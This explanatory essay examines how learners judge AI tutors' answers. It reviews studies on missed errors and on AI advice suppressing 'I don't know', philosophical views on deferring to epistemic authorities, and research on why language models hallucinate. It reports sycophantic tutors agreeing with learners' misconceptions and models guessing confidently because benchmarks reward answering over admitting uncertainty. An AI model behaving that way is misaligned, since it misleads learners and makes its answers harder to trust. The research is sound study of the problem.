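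Some learners may have noticed an error and not bothered to report it, or suspected one without being sure enough to report it. The scores give a rough idea of how many noticed. The midpoints of the two score ranges are 27.5% for learners shown errors and 63% for the comparison group. If everyone who noticed an error did as well as the comparison group and everyone else got the problem wrong, about 44% noticed, because 44% of 63% is about 27.5%. The figure would be lower if some of the others got the problem right anyway. It could be higher if many learners noticed the error but still couldn't solve the problem, though noticing would then have helped them little.

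### Checking only when something seems wrong

Li and her colleagues also surveyed and interviewed participants about how they had judged the replies. Some had checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and otherwise felt no need to.

This habit makes sense for an expert, who can't look up everything and knows enough to notice most errors. The table shows why it works badly for a novice.

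| What the learner already believes | If the tutor is right | If the tutor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | They agree, and she moves on | They conflict, and she checks |
| Nothing either way | She accepts the right answer | She accepts the error |
| The tutor's wrong answer | They conflict, and she may correct herself | They agree, and she is surer of the error |

The habit catches the tutor's errors only when the learner already believes the right answer, and a novice often doesn't. Ruth's p-value question belongs in the bottom row. She already held the misconception and the tutor confirmed it, so nothing prompted her to open the textbook. A sycophantic tutor makes such cases more common because it agrees with learners' mistakes, when disagreement would have prompted them to check.

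The same thing happens with automatic marking. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced grading mistakes to see how they affected learning. According to Orgill's (2026) summary, marking wrong answers as right harmed learning because students were less likely to suspect the grader when it had marked them correct. Marking right answers as wrong harmed only some students, and those who were less affected were probably more engaged with the material.

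The habit can work well when a student already has their own answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a conversation in which ChatGPT gives the mean of some scores as 11. The student asks, "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologises and corrects itself. The student could object because they already had another figure. If they had asked what a mean was for, they would have had nothing to compare the answer with.

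Prior knowledge made the same difference in an experiment with physics students and an early version of ChatGPT. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students rated four answers to each question, all labelled as ChatGPT's. But the researchers had written one as a sample solution, and the other three were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The more students thought they knew about a topic, the more clearly they preferred the sample solution. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics, which most had not studied, they rated one of the flawed answers as highly as the sample solution.

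Students may not realise how many errors they miss. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the errors students described were mostly invented citations and facts. The paper suggests that this reflects which errors are easy to detect rather than which are most common, since a learner needs to know the subject to recognise flawed reasoning. If Ruth remembers catching several of the tutor's errors, she may conclude that she is good at catching them. But she can't remember the errors she missed, so she can't tell from memory what share she caught.

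### Learners who trust the chatbot more than themselves

Some participants in the statistics experiment accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, even when the answers conflicted with their own understanding. They felt that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on a new topic. Li attributes this partly to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

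*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) looked more closely at who checks a chatbot's answers. In the study, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer, while others checked none. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants were paid for answering, not for being right, so some may have just wanted to finish. Still, the result is evidence against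 the idea that learners mainly check the answers that most need checking.

Even a learner who notices an error may not trust the chatbot less afterwards. Many of the Chinese middle-school students interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) blamed wrong answers on how they had used the chatbot. They rephrased the question, and one described opening a new chat after repeated errors. Rephrasing sometimes helps, but a student who blames her own wording for each failure will never count the failures against the tutor, so she can't build the kind of track record that Goldman recommends.

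### Who missed more, and whom the errors hurt more

In the statistics experiment, people with less experience with chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. The errors lowered practice scores more among people who knew less statistics beforehand and among women.

The two lists don't match, which suggests that reporting an error and being protected from it are partly separate. A non-native speaker might notice a problem but hesitate to report it in English. It is unclear why women's scores fell further. The finding about prior knowledge is the easiest to explain, since someone who knows a little statistics can use that knowledge when the chatbot is wrong. It is also the most worrying, because the chatbot's errors do the most harm to the students who most need a tutor.

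These comparisons are less secure than the main result. The study was a *quasi-experiment*, meaning that the researchers did not fully randomise the groups. They used statistical methods to estimate what the errors caused, but these can't rule out every difference between the groups. A gap of 30 points or more in practice scores is unlikely to come entirely from such differences, but smaller gaps between subgroups of 177 people might.

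The researchers also deliberately chose errors that mattered for the topic. The results therefore show what can happen when a tutor makes a relevant error, but not how often tutors make one. Real error rates vary widely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial of LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, in which human tutors checked 3,617 draft messages and flagged factual errors in only five. At that rate, a student who missed every error would still seldom come to harm. But GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, got only 57% of answers right on a set of conceptual questions about electricity and magnetism, given as screenshots.

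### Students who did catch the errors

That second figure comes from *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), where students were also far better at catching errors than the statistics learners were. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism, with one wrong solution in each pair. The students had to say whether each solution was correct, without using AI. They rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and accepted the right ones 79% of the time.

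Several differences could explain the gap between 92% and 15%. All the engineering students had taken or were taking a relevant course, so many of them could work out the answer and compare. They also knew their task was to judge the solutions, half of which were wrong. The statistics learners had practice problems to finish, and looking for errors was extra work. The engineering students also seem to have been suspicious of the solutions, since they rejected 16 right answers and accepted only six wrong ones. A student who read every reply that suspiciously would catch many errors but also reject a good deal of correct help.

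The engineering students who used AI more often tended to do worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (a correlation of −0.36). This seems to conflict with the finding that people with little chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Perhaps some experience teaches people what chatbots get wrong, while heavy use makes them less careful. Or perhaps weaker students use AI more. With only 38 students and four problems, the correlation could also be largely due to chance.

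In a mathematics experiment reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. In the second group half of the feedback contained errors, in the third all of it did, and the fourth received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always right improved significantly more than those who received none, and, more surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback was always wrong.

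Steinbach and her colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group thought harder because they noticed the errors. These learners spent more time on the problems than the group without feedback, and they were more confused. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at spotting wrong feedback. If this explanation is right, an error can help learners only when they suspect it.

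Students soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, but an ordinary AI tutor is right often enough that they can come to trust it despite its mistakes. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time was closer to ordinary use, though its feedback was still far less accurate than what most real students get. The researchers report no significant advantage for this group over having no feedback. Mixed feedback may still have helped, since a small benefit can fail to reach significance, but the encouraging result comes from the least realistic condition.

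Children can catch errors too when they know the material. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils in Years 3 to 5 work with a robot that ran on ChatGPT. Most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever their year group. Pupils who could answer a question themselves were better at spotting the robot's mistakes. So an eight-year-old who can do the sum may be better able to catch a tutor's mistakes than an adult who has just started learning about p-values.

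Older children who call a chatbot trustworthy don't always mean that it is accurate. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of those aged 10 to 13 deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they worked as intended. Those aged 14 to 18 more often linked trust to a chatbot being open about its limits and uncertainty. A teacher who asks students whether they trust the AI tutor may therefore learn little about whether they believe its answers.

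### Giving up "I don't know"

A student who realises that she doesn't know something has a reason to look it up. An AI answer can remove that reason before she acts on it. In July 2026, the news site The Next Web reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) that access to AI advice had cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%, while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The article presents these figures as results of one study, but they come from different experiments in the same paper.

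*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five online experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was given the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. Some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers chose such questions to make sure that any drop in "I don't know" answers was not simply the effect of good advice. Stronger models often got most of the questions right.

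In the last three experiments, the researchers also told some participants that they would gain 10 cents for each right answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gain nor lose by declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | How the advice appeared | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
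|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | Pre-recorded, on request | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | Pre-recorded, on request | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Pre-recorded, on request | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Pre-recorded, automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is from experiment 1b, which repeated experiment 1a with stored answers because the live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The accuracy figures combine the participants in experiments 2 to 4 who had no money at stake. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, and there "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess. The size of the drop varied, but after it almost nobody in any experiment declined to answer unless money was at stake, and few did even then.

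These people may have had fairly good reasons to believe the advice if AI had served them well before, even though it was unreliable on these six questions. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. The payment rule also made it worth answering whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so they were right to answer given how confident they were. But only 17% of their answers were correct. Their mistake was being so confident, because an eloquent paragraph about a pirate ship had given them little reason to be.

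Holding beliefs that conflicted with the AI's advice didn't protect people well either. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. Marcoccia and her colleagues point out that the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as supplying answers people didn't have. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, but others were probably lost because people half remembered the film and accepted the model's answer instead. These people began in the top row of the earlier table, with the right answer, and still ended up with the error.

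In experiment 3, money reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%. The stakes were small, and larger ones might help more. Nobody has shown that people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when AI advice is usually right, or in a course where the student wants to learn the answer and not just give one. The experiments also tested recall of films, a subject few people need to understand.

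### What it is worth to have noticed nothing

Suppose Ruth's tutor is right about 90% of the questions she asks about statistics, and she notices nothing wrong with a reply. If she noticed errors as often as the statistics learners reported them, she would miss 85% of the wrong replies. Assume, generously, that she never suspects a correct reply. The likelihood ratio is then 100 to 85, or about 1.2, and her confidence in the reply should rise from 90% to 91.4%. The fact that she noticed nothing is therefore almost no reason for her to trust the reply more. It would be a good reason for a student with the engineers' detection rates, because the ratio would be about 10 and confidence should rise to 98.9%.

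Missing most errors also weakens the evidence she gets from a long run of apparently good answers. Suppose she has asked 50 questions and noticed no mistakes. If she catches 15% of errors, a tutor that is wrong 10% of the time has a 47% chance of producing this record, and one that is wrong 2% of the time has an 86% chance. The record therefore favours the better tutor by less than two to one. If she caught every error, it would favour the better tutor by about 70 to one.

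Ruth could do better by checking some answers whether or not they look suspicious. If she looked up every fifth reply in her textbook and always understood what she found, she would catch about 20% of the tutor's errors, slightly more than the learners who were offered a bonus to look for them. More usefully, she would get a fair estimate of how often the tutor is wrong on questions the textbook covers, which she can't get by checking only the answers that look suspicious.

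The tutor could also prompt the check, and Li's group has since tried a chatbot that always sounds unsure, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026). Li advises instructors to consider keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introducing them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. By then, more students would have correct answers of their own that conflict with the tutor's mistakes. But Ruth would have to do without the tutor in the weeks when she has the most questions.

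## Whether to replace one's own reasons with the tutor's answer

Suppose Ruth has checked enough of her AI tutor's answers to know that the tutor is much more accurate than she is. An exercise for her circuits course asks whether the equation x³ − 2x = 21 has a whole-number solution. After ten minutes she finds x = 3 and answers yes. The tutor answers no.

A student who has spent ten minutes working on a problem could treat the tutor's answer as a strong reason and weigh it against her own, as the *total-evidence view* recommends. Or she could set her own reasons aside and believe the tutor, as the *pre-emption view* requires. The two views usually lead to the same answer, but they differ on whether her work should affect what she believes. This difference matters to someone taking the course to learn how to do such work.

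### The argument from accuracy

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons on the question rather than simply be added to them. On this view, people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. They can still remember the reasons they replace. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh her hurry against the law.

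Zagzebski accepts that objects such as GPS systems can be authoritative, though she thinks authority between people is stronger because it involves trust. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding. But the main argument for pre-emption requires only that the source be right more often than the person consulting it.

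That argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If I give an authority's view extra weight but still make up my own mind, my error rate falls to the authority's only when I end up agreeing with it, and otherwise stays as high as before. So I can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always predict green, so they are right 75% of the time.

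Suppose Ruth gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and the tutor gets 95% right. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so she does no better or worse than usual on the questions the tutor gets wrong. On 100 questions, both are right on 57, both are wrong on two, and they disagree on the other 41. The tutor is right on 38 of those and Ruth on three, so she is right in about 7% of their disagreements.

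She gets 95 questions right if she always follows the tutor, but about 83 if she keeps her own answer in a randomly chosen third of the disagreements. Raz is right that this sort of compromise is a mistake.

### What it takes to override the tutor

Ruth can do better than choosing at random, though, because when she and the tutor disagree, the odds are 38 to 3, or about 12.7 to 1, that the tutor is right. This is the tutor's odds of being right, 19 to 1, divided by hers, 1.5 to 1. She should keep her own answer only if she has further evidence with a likelihood ratio above 12.7 in her favour.

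The evidence must be new. The working that led her to x = 3 can't count again, because the 60% already reflects how often such working leads her to the right answer. Feeling sure is new evidence, but it is usually weak. If she feels sure about 60% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, its likelihood ratio is only 2. Rereading her working may give slightly stronger evidence. If she finds no mistake in 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the chance that she is right from 7% to 19%.

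Substituting her solution back into the equation is a much better check. Ruth puts 3 for x and gets 27 − 6 = 21, as the equation requires. Suppose this check confirms 95% of her right answers and, because of slips in arithmetic, 2% of her wrong ones. It is then 47.5 times as likely to confirm a right answer as a wrong one, and the chance that she is right rises to 79%. The sum is short enough to repeat until she has no real doubt left. The tutor has made one of its rare mistakes, and she should keep her answer.

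The table shows how she would do under different rules if every question allowed these checks.

| What Ruth does when she and the tutor disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 60 |
| Keeps her own in a third of cases, at random | 83 |
| Keeps her own if rereading reveals no mistake | 86 |
| Always follows the tutor | 95 |
| Keeps her own only if substitution confirms it | 97 |

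The last row supports one of Lackey's replies to Raz. She argues that following an authority every time is worse than making exceptions when you are certain it is wrong or when its claim is highly doubtful. The table also shows that the choice of exception matters, since a student who makes one whenever rereading reassures her does much worse than a student who makes none.

Lackey also argues that even if following the authority every time were best, this wouldn't show that its word should *replace* one's own reasons. Ruth could weigh her own reasons along with the tutor's answer and still choose the tutor's answer every time. With the numbers above, weighing would make her 97% confident when she and the tutor agree and 93% confident when they don't, while pre-emption would make her 95% confident throughout. Both methods give 95 right answers, but Ruth can tell which answers are slightly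 less likely to be right only if she weighs.

Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, uses a birdwatching example to show why agreement should count. A man who has lost his glasses hears a song and thinks it is a red cardinal's. His sister doesn't know the song, but she can see the bright red bird and tells him it is a cardinal. She is better placed to identify the bird, but he now has two independent reasons for his belief, and it would be irrational to drop the first.

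Ruth could also believe neither answer. Zagzebski discusses this option in reply to the philosopher Arnon Keren, who points out that suspending judgement at least avoids error. If Ruth suspended judgement in all 41 disagreements, she would avoid three false beliefs and give up 38 true ones. That is worthwhile only if she thinks a false belief is more than 12.7 times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski adds that authorities can suspend judgement too, and that we should then do the same, but this advice is of little use with a tutor that answers every question.

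### When errors overlap or the tutor is weak

The figure of 12.7 depends on how accurate Ruth and the tutor are and on how their errors are related. Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

| Situation | Share of questions on which they disagree | Ruth is right when they disagree | Ratio she needs to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth 60%, tutor 95%, independent errors | 41% | 7% | 12.7 |
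| The tutor has already taken her reasons into account | 39% | 5% | 19 |
| She is right on only one in five of the tutor's errors | 37% | 3% | 36 |
| She is right on all the tutor's errors | 45% | 11% | 8 |
| The tutor is right only 70% of the time | 46% | 39% | 1.6 |
| Ruth is right 90% of the time | 14% | 32% | 2.1 |

If some questions are hard for everyone, Ruth will tend to be wrong on the ones the tutor gets wrong, and she should be even more reluctant to override it. She has more reason to trust her own answer if the tutor makes errors she doesn't, such as misreading a diagram. But even if she were right every time the tutor was wrong, she would be right in only one disagreement in nine, so she would still need a good check before choosing her answer over the tutor's.

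A weaker tutor makes a much bigger difference. If it is right on 70% of questions of this kind, Ruth needs only to reread her working and find no mistake to be justified in keeping her answer. In Deutsch and Oca's study, GPT-5.1 got only 57% of a set of electricity questions right. If a tutor did that badly on yes-or-no questions, Ruth would be right in 53% of their disagreements and should prefer her own answer even without checking it. Jäger (2022) observes in *Epistemic Authority* that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. So Ruth needs to know how accurate the tutor is on this kind of question.

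### Whether a novice can weigh her own reasons

The calculations assume that Ruth knows how good her evidence is. Defenders of pre-emption can reply that novices are bad at judging this. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert has usually considered all the relevant evidence a layperson has, and has reasoned better about it. If the layperson adds her own reasons to the expert's judgement, her confidence will move at least slightly away from the expert's, and so probably away from the better judgement. She may be counting the same evidence twice, using evidence the expert knows to be irrelevant, or weighing the evidence wrongly.

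The second row of the table describes the situation Grundmann has in mind, in which Ruth should be 95% confident in the tutor's answer whether or not she agrees with it. If she mistakenly treated her own answer as independent evidence, her confidence would be 93% or 97%, so counting the evidence twice would do little harm. Overrating herself could do much more harm. If she thought she was right 90% of the time, she would believe that a ratio of 2.1 was enough to override the tutor. She would then think she was justified in keeping her answer whenever she reread her working and found no mistake, and she would get 86 questions right instead of 95.

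A beginner's strong feeling that an answer must be wrong is also a poor guide. Grundmann describes a student on an introductory logic course who finds an argument clearly invalid. The instructor tells him it is valid but has no time to explain why. Grundmann thinks the student ought to believe her, and this seems right, because beginners often find valid arguments absurd.

Grundmann says his argument doesn't apply if there is reason to believe that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that more than one answer would be rational. Human teachers can lack relevant evidence too. Jäger tells the story of the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining.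 Bocheński followed him, but seems to have had good reasons that the instructor never heard.

An AI tutor is often in the instructor's position, because it may have little information about the course beyond what the student types. Suppose Ruth has to say whether x² + 5x = 0 has a solution among the natural numbers. The solutions are 0 and −5, so the answer depends on whether 0 counts as a natural number, and mathematicians use both conventions. If Ruth knows that her lecturer counts 0 and that the tutor's answer excludes it, she has a decisive reason to answer yes, which the tutor lacks.

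Grundmann can also accept the substitution check, because he defines an expert's domain partly by the methods that make her superior. An astronomer is better than the rest of us at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing whether it is in the sky. Similarly, Ruth may be about as good as the tutor at working out 27 − 6, so pre-emption need not cover that step. Jäger objects that if a question leaves the astronomer's domain once a layperson can settle it by looking, she also loses her authority when the comet appears exactly where she predicted. This consequence is odd, but it doesn't affect what Ruth should do about her equation, since both sides can let her keep the answer.

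### An adviser instead of an authority

Lackey also objects to pre-emption for reasons other than its effect on accuracy. Suppose a doctor prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour, for life. Zagzebski says you can then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But Lackey asks how the advice could strike you as absurd if everything else you know about pills no longer counts. Grundmann answers that you still have the replaced reasons in mind and they can make the advice seem absurd, though he denies that this is enough to justify rejecting it.

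Lackey also warns that if you replace your own reasons with an authority's answer and later lose faith in the authority, you will have little left to go on, because you will have had no reason to look for other evidence or think about how your beliefs fit together. A student faces this risk because her university may replace its tutor with a worse one or discover that an update has damaged it. If she has kept her own reasons, she can at least review the tutor's answers and decide which still look right.

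Lackey therefore proposes that we treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they weigh the testimony of experts from both sides. An adviser should also be able to explain her advice. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen any of the test results tells a patient, on the word of a reliable colleague, that he has pancreatic cancer. She may know that the diagnosis is right, but she can't answer his questions about it, so Lackey thinks it is improper for her simply to assert it as an expert.

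Lackey's adviser model is better guidance on how to use an AI tutor's explanations than on which tutor to consult. She thinks we can often tell who explains things clearly and listens well even if we can't tell who is right. But language models can be fluent even when they are unreliable, and an AI tutor looks like a good adviser because it can nearly always produce an answer to a follow-up question.

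In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that AI worsens three familiar problems with pre-emption. The first is uncritical deference. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, so users assume that it has already considered their own reasons. The second is that people can become stuck with a bad authority. AI systems often shape what their users see, and Lange thinks they lack signs of failure such as hesitation. The third is that people give up their own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system may not know which features of the scan it relied on.

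The first two problems clearly apply to AI tutors. The third applies better to a system that returns only a diagnosis than to a tutor that writes out a solution. Ruth can read the tutor's steps and check some of them, although the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, in which the AI's output is one reason among the user's others. In practice, the user withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

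- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Otherwise, she defers. The convention about 0 that Ruth's lecturer uses is a reason of the last kind. Lange suggests that a user can give the AI such reasons and ask it to reconsider. If the tutor may be sycophantic, Ruth should do this in a new conversation, stating the convention but not her own answer.

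That final instruction to defer makes Lange's view closer to Grundmann's than the labels suggest. Both would have Ruth follow an accurate tutor on most questions, except when she has evidence that it lacks. They differ more over how many systems qualify. Lange wants a record of sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer, and thinks few current AI systems meet these conditions. Models have become more accurate since Lange wrote, but accuracy is only one of the conditions. Ruth's tutor, for example, may have no way to warn students about topics it handles badly.

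### When the aim is understanding

So far, the aim has been to get the right answer. Jäger proposed a different aim in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). The paper contrasts a "Hobbesian" authority, whose word replaces our reasons, with a "Socratic" one, who helps us put our own reasons in order. A Socratic authority may not know the answer, but she can introduce new considerations and show how much weight the old ones deserve. Jäger points out that teachers typically want pupils to see where they were right and where they went wrong, not to abandon all their reasons and adopt the teacher's view.

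Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, describe understanding as a balance among a person's beliefs, methods and standards, which should support one another. A student may know something is out of balance but not know what to change. Or she may think everything fits when it doesn't, as Ruth did when the tutor confirmed her mistake about p-values. In either case she needs someone who can see the subject from her position, an ability Jäger and Malfatti call *epistemic empathy*.

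Zagzebski can accept much of this. She holds that testimony can't give people moral understanding, although others can help them reach it. If the same is true of mathematics, pre-emption determines what Ruth should believe about the equation, but she has to acquire understanding in some other way. A student who treats the question as settled, though, may never examine her own reasons.

Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, asks whether a chatbot can help people understand a subject. The answer depends partly on what understanding is. If understanding something just means knowing a correct explanation of it, an accurate chatbot can provide that understanding. Malfatti assumes that understanding also requires a well-connected system of thought.

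Malfatti imagines a pupil on a school trip to Lake Constance who sees flamingos and supposes they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher replies that there is no zoo nearby and suggests climate change instead. She points out that they are wearing shirts in mid-November and reminds the pupil of the green parrots they saw in the school courtyard the week before, connecting things the pupil already knew but had never put together.

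Malfatti then told ChatGPT 4.0 that she had seen wild flamingos at the lake and added, "Weird, right?" It suggested that the birds might have strayed while migrating, escaped, or been released. Malfatti was impressed that it responded to her puzzlement without being asked an explicit question and that it offered several possibilities. It also produced a version of the answer for a four-year-old. When she wrote that she thought the Earth was flat, it described the scientific consensus and encouraged her to examine the evidence. When she asked for arguments to convince her friends, it supplied some but warned that the evidence didn't support them.

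These few conversations between an old model and a philosopher who already understood the subject show that a chatbot can produce the kind of reply a good teacher might give. They don't show that a learner would understand more after reading it. The flamingo reply also lacked the links to the pupil's own experience that were the best part of the imagined teacher's reply. The comparison is a little unfair, since ChatGPT knew nothing about the pupil's week, and Malfatti expects systems with more information about their users to do better.

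Malfatti doesn't think a teacher has to believe what she teaches. She discusses Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because she thinks she has a duty to follow the scientific evidence. So an AI tutor's lack of beliefs need not disqualify it. But Malfatti argues that a good teacher must care about her students' intellectual well-being for its own sake, which ChatGPT can't do, though it may behave as if it did. She expects a teacher who cares to be more dependable. For example, if a student wants only to memorise facts for a pub quiz, such a teacher will try to interest him in something better.

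Ruth can't inspect a tutor's motives, and she would benefit from good teaching whatever produced it. Still, the quiz example is a reason to test how a tutor responds when a student wants only the answer, as Ruth may at midnight with an exercise due in the morning. A tutor that always gives students what they ask for will give her the answer, while a good teacher might first ask to see her working.

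### Accepting an answer before seeing why

Ruth may not have to choose between following an accurate tutor and thinking for herself. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from *accepting* it, which roughly means using it as a premise. Malfatti uses this distinction to explain how a teacher can reason from a pupil's mistaken view without sharing it. A student could likewise reason from a tutor's answer, without believing it, to see whether it makes sense.

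One of Grundmann's examples is a good test. A rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator is lengthened by 12 metres and raised to the same height above the ground all the way round. Most people feel that the gap between the rope and the ground would be close to zero. Suppose Ruth gives that answer because 12 metres is tiny compared with 40,000 kilometres, and the tutor answers 1.9 metres.

The student can accept the tutor's answer of 1.9 metres for the moment and ask what would have to be true for it to be right. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so adding 12 metres to the circumference adds 12 ÷ 2π, or about 1.9 metres, to the radius, whatever the circle's size. The gap would therefore be the same around a football. If she rejected the tutor's answer as absurd, she would keep her mistake, and if she simply replaced her own answer with it, she would have the right number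 but might still be baffled when someone asked about the football.

Her original reason also had some merit. Twelve metres is a tiny fraction of the Earth's circumference, about three ten-millionths, and 1.9 metres is the same fraction of its radius. Her mistake was to think that a tiny fraction of something so large must be a tiny distance. She has now found the proper place for her own reason, as Jäger recommends, partly because she took the tutor's answer seriously enough to look for her mistake.

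A student can accept an answer provisionally while working out why it holds, at least when she is able to understand the explanation. This is harder when the tutor is wrong, because she may talk herself into a bad explanation, perhaps with the tutor's help. Suppose she finds a satisfying explanation for 60% of the tutor's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. In a disagreement where she was 93% confident in the tutor's answer, finding such an explanation should raise her confidence to 97%, and failing to find one should lower it to 86%.

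At 86%, she should still choose the tutor's answer if she has to hand something in, but she now has a reason to mark it as unexplained and ask her teacher about it in the morning. On a strict version of pre-emption, her failure to see why the answer is right wouldn't count against the answer, because that failure is only another of her own reasons. On the total-evidence view, it counts a little. This rarely changes which answer she should give tonight, but it helps her decide which answers to go back to.

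## Why language models guess, and what their stated confidence is worth

Ruth would have less to check if her AI tutor told her which of its answers were doubtful. A good teacher does this by saying "I think so, but look it up." Language models often give a wrong answer instead of saying they are unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

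Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood of this kind a *hallucination*. Kalai and his colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, compare the models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no marks. They published an updated analysis in *Nature* the following year.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it answers and none if it declines. Answering raises its average score even if the chance of being right is only 1%.

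An examiner can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty at t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A right answer earns one point, and not answering earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

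| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores zero under both rules, so without a penalty for wrong answers it is always the worst choice. With a penalty of 3, it is the best choice when the model is less than 75% likely to be right.

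Most of the tests that developers care about have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

They also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The older model scored higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, so its lower score came from declining to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar trade-off, with o4-mini getting 24%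 right and 75% wrong, and the newer model getting 22% right and 26% wrong.

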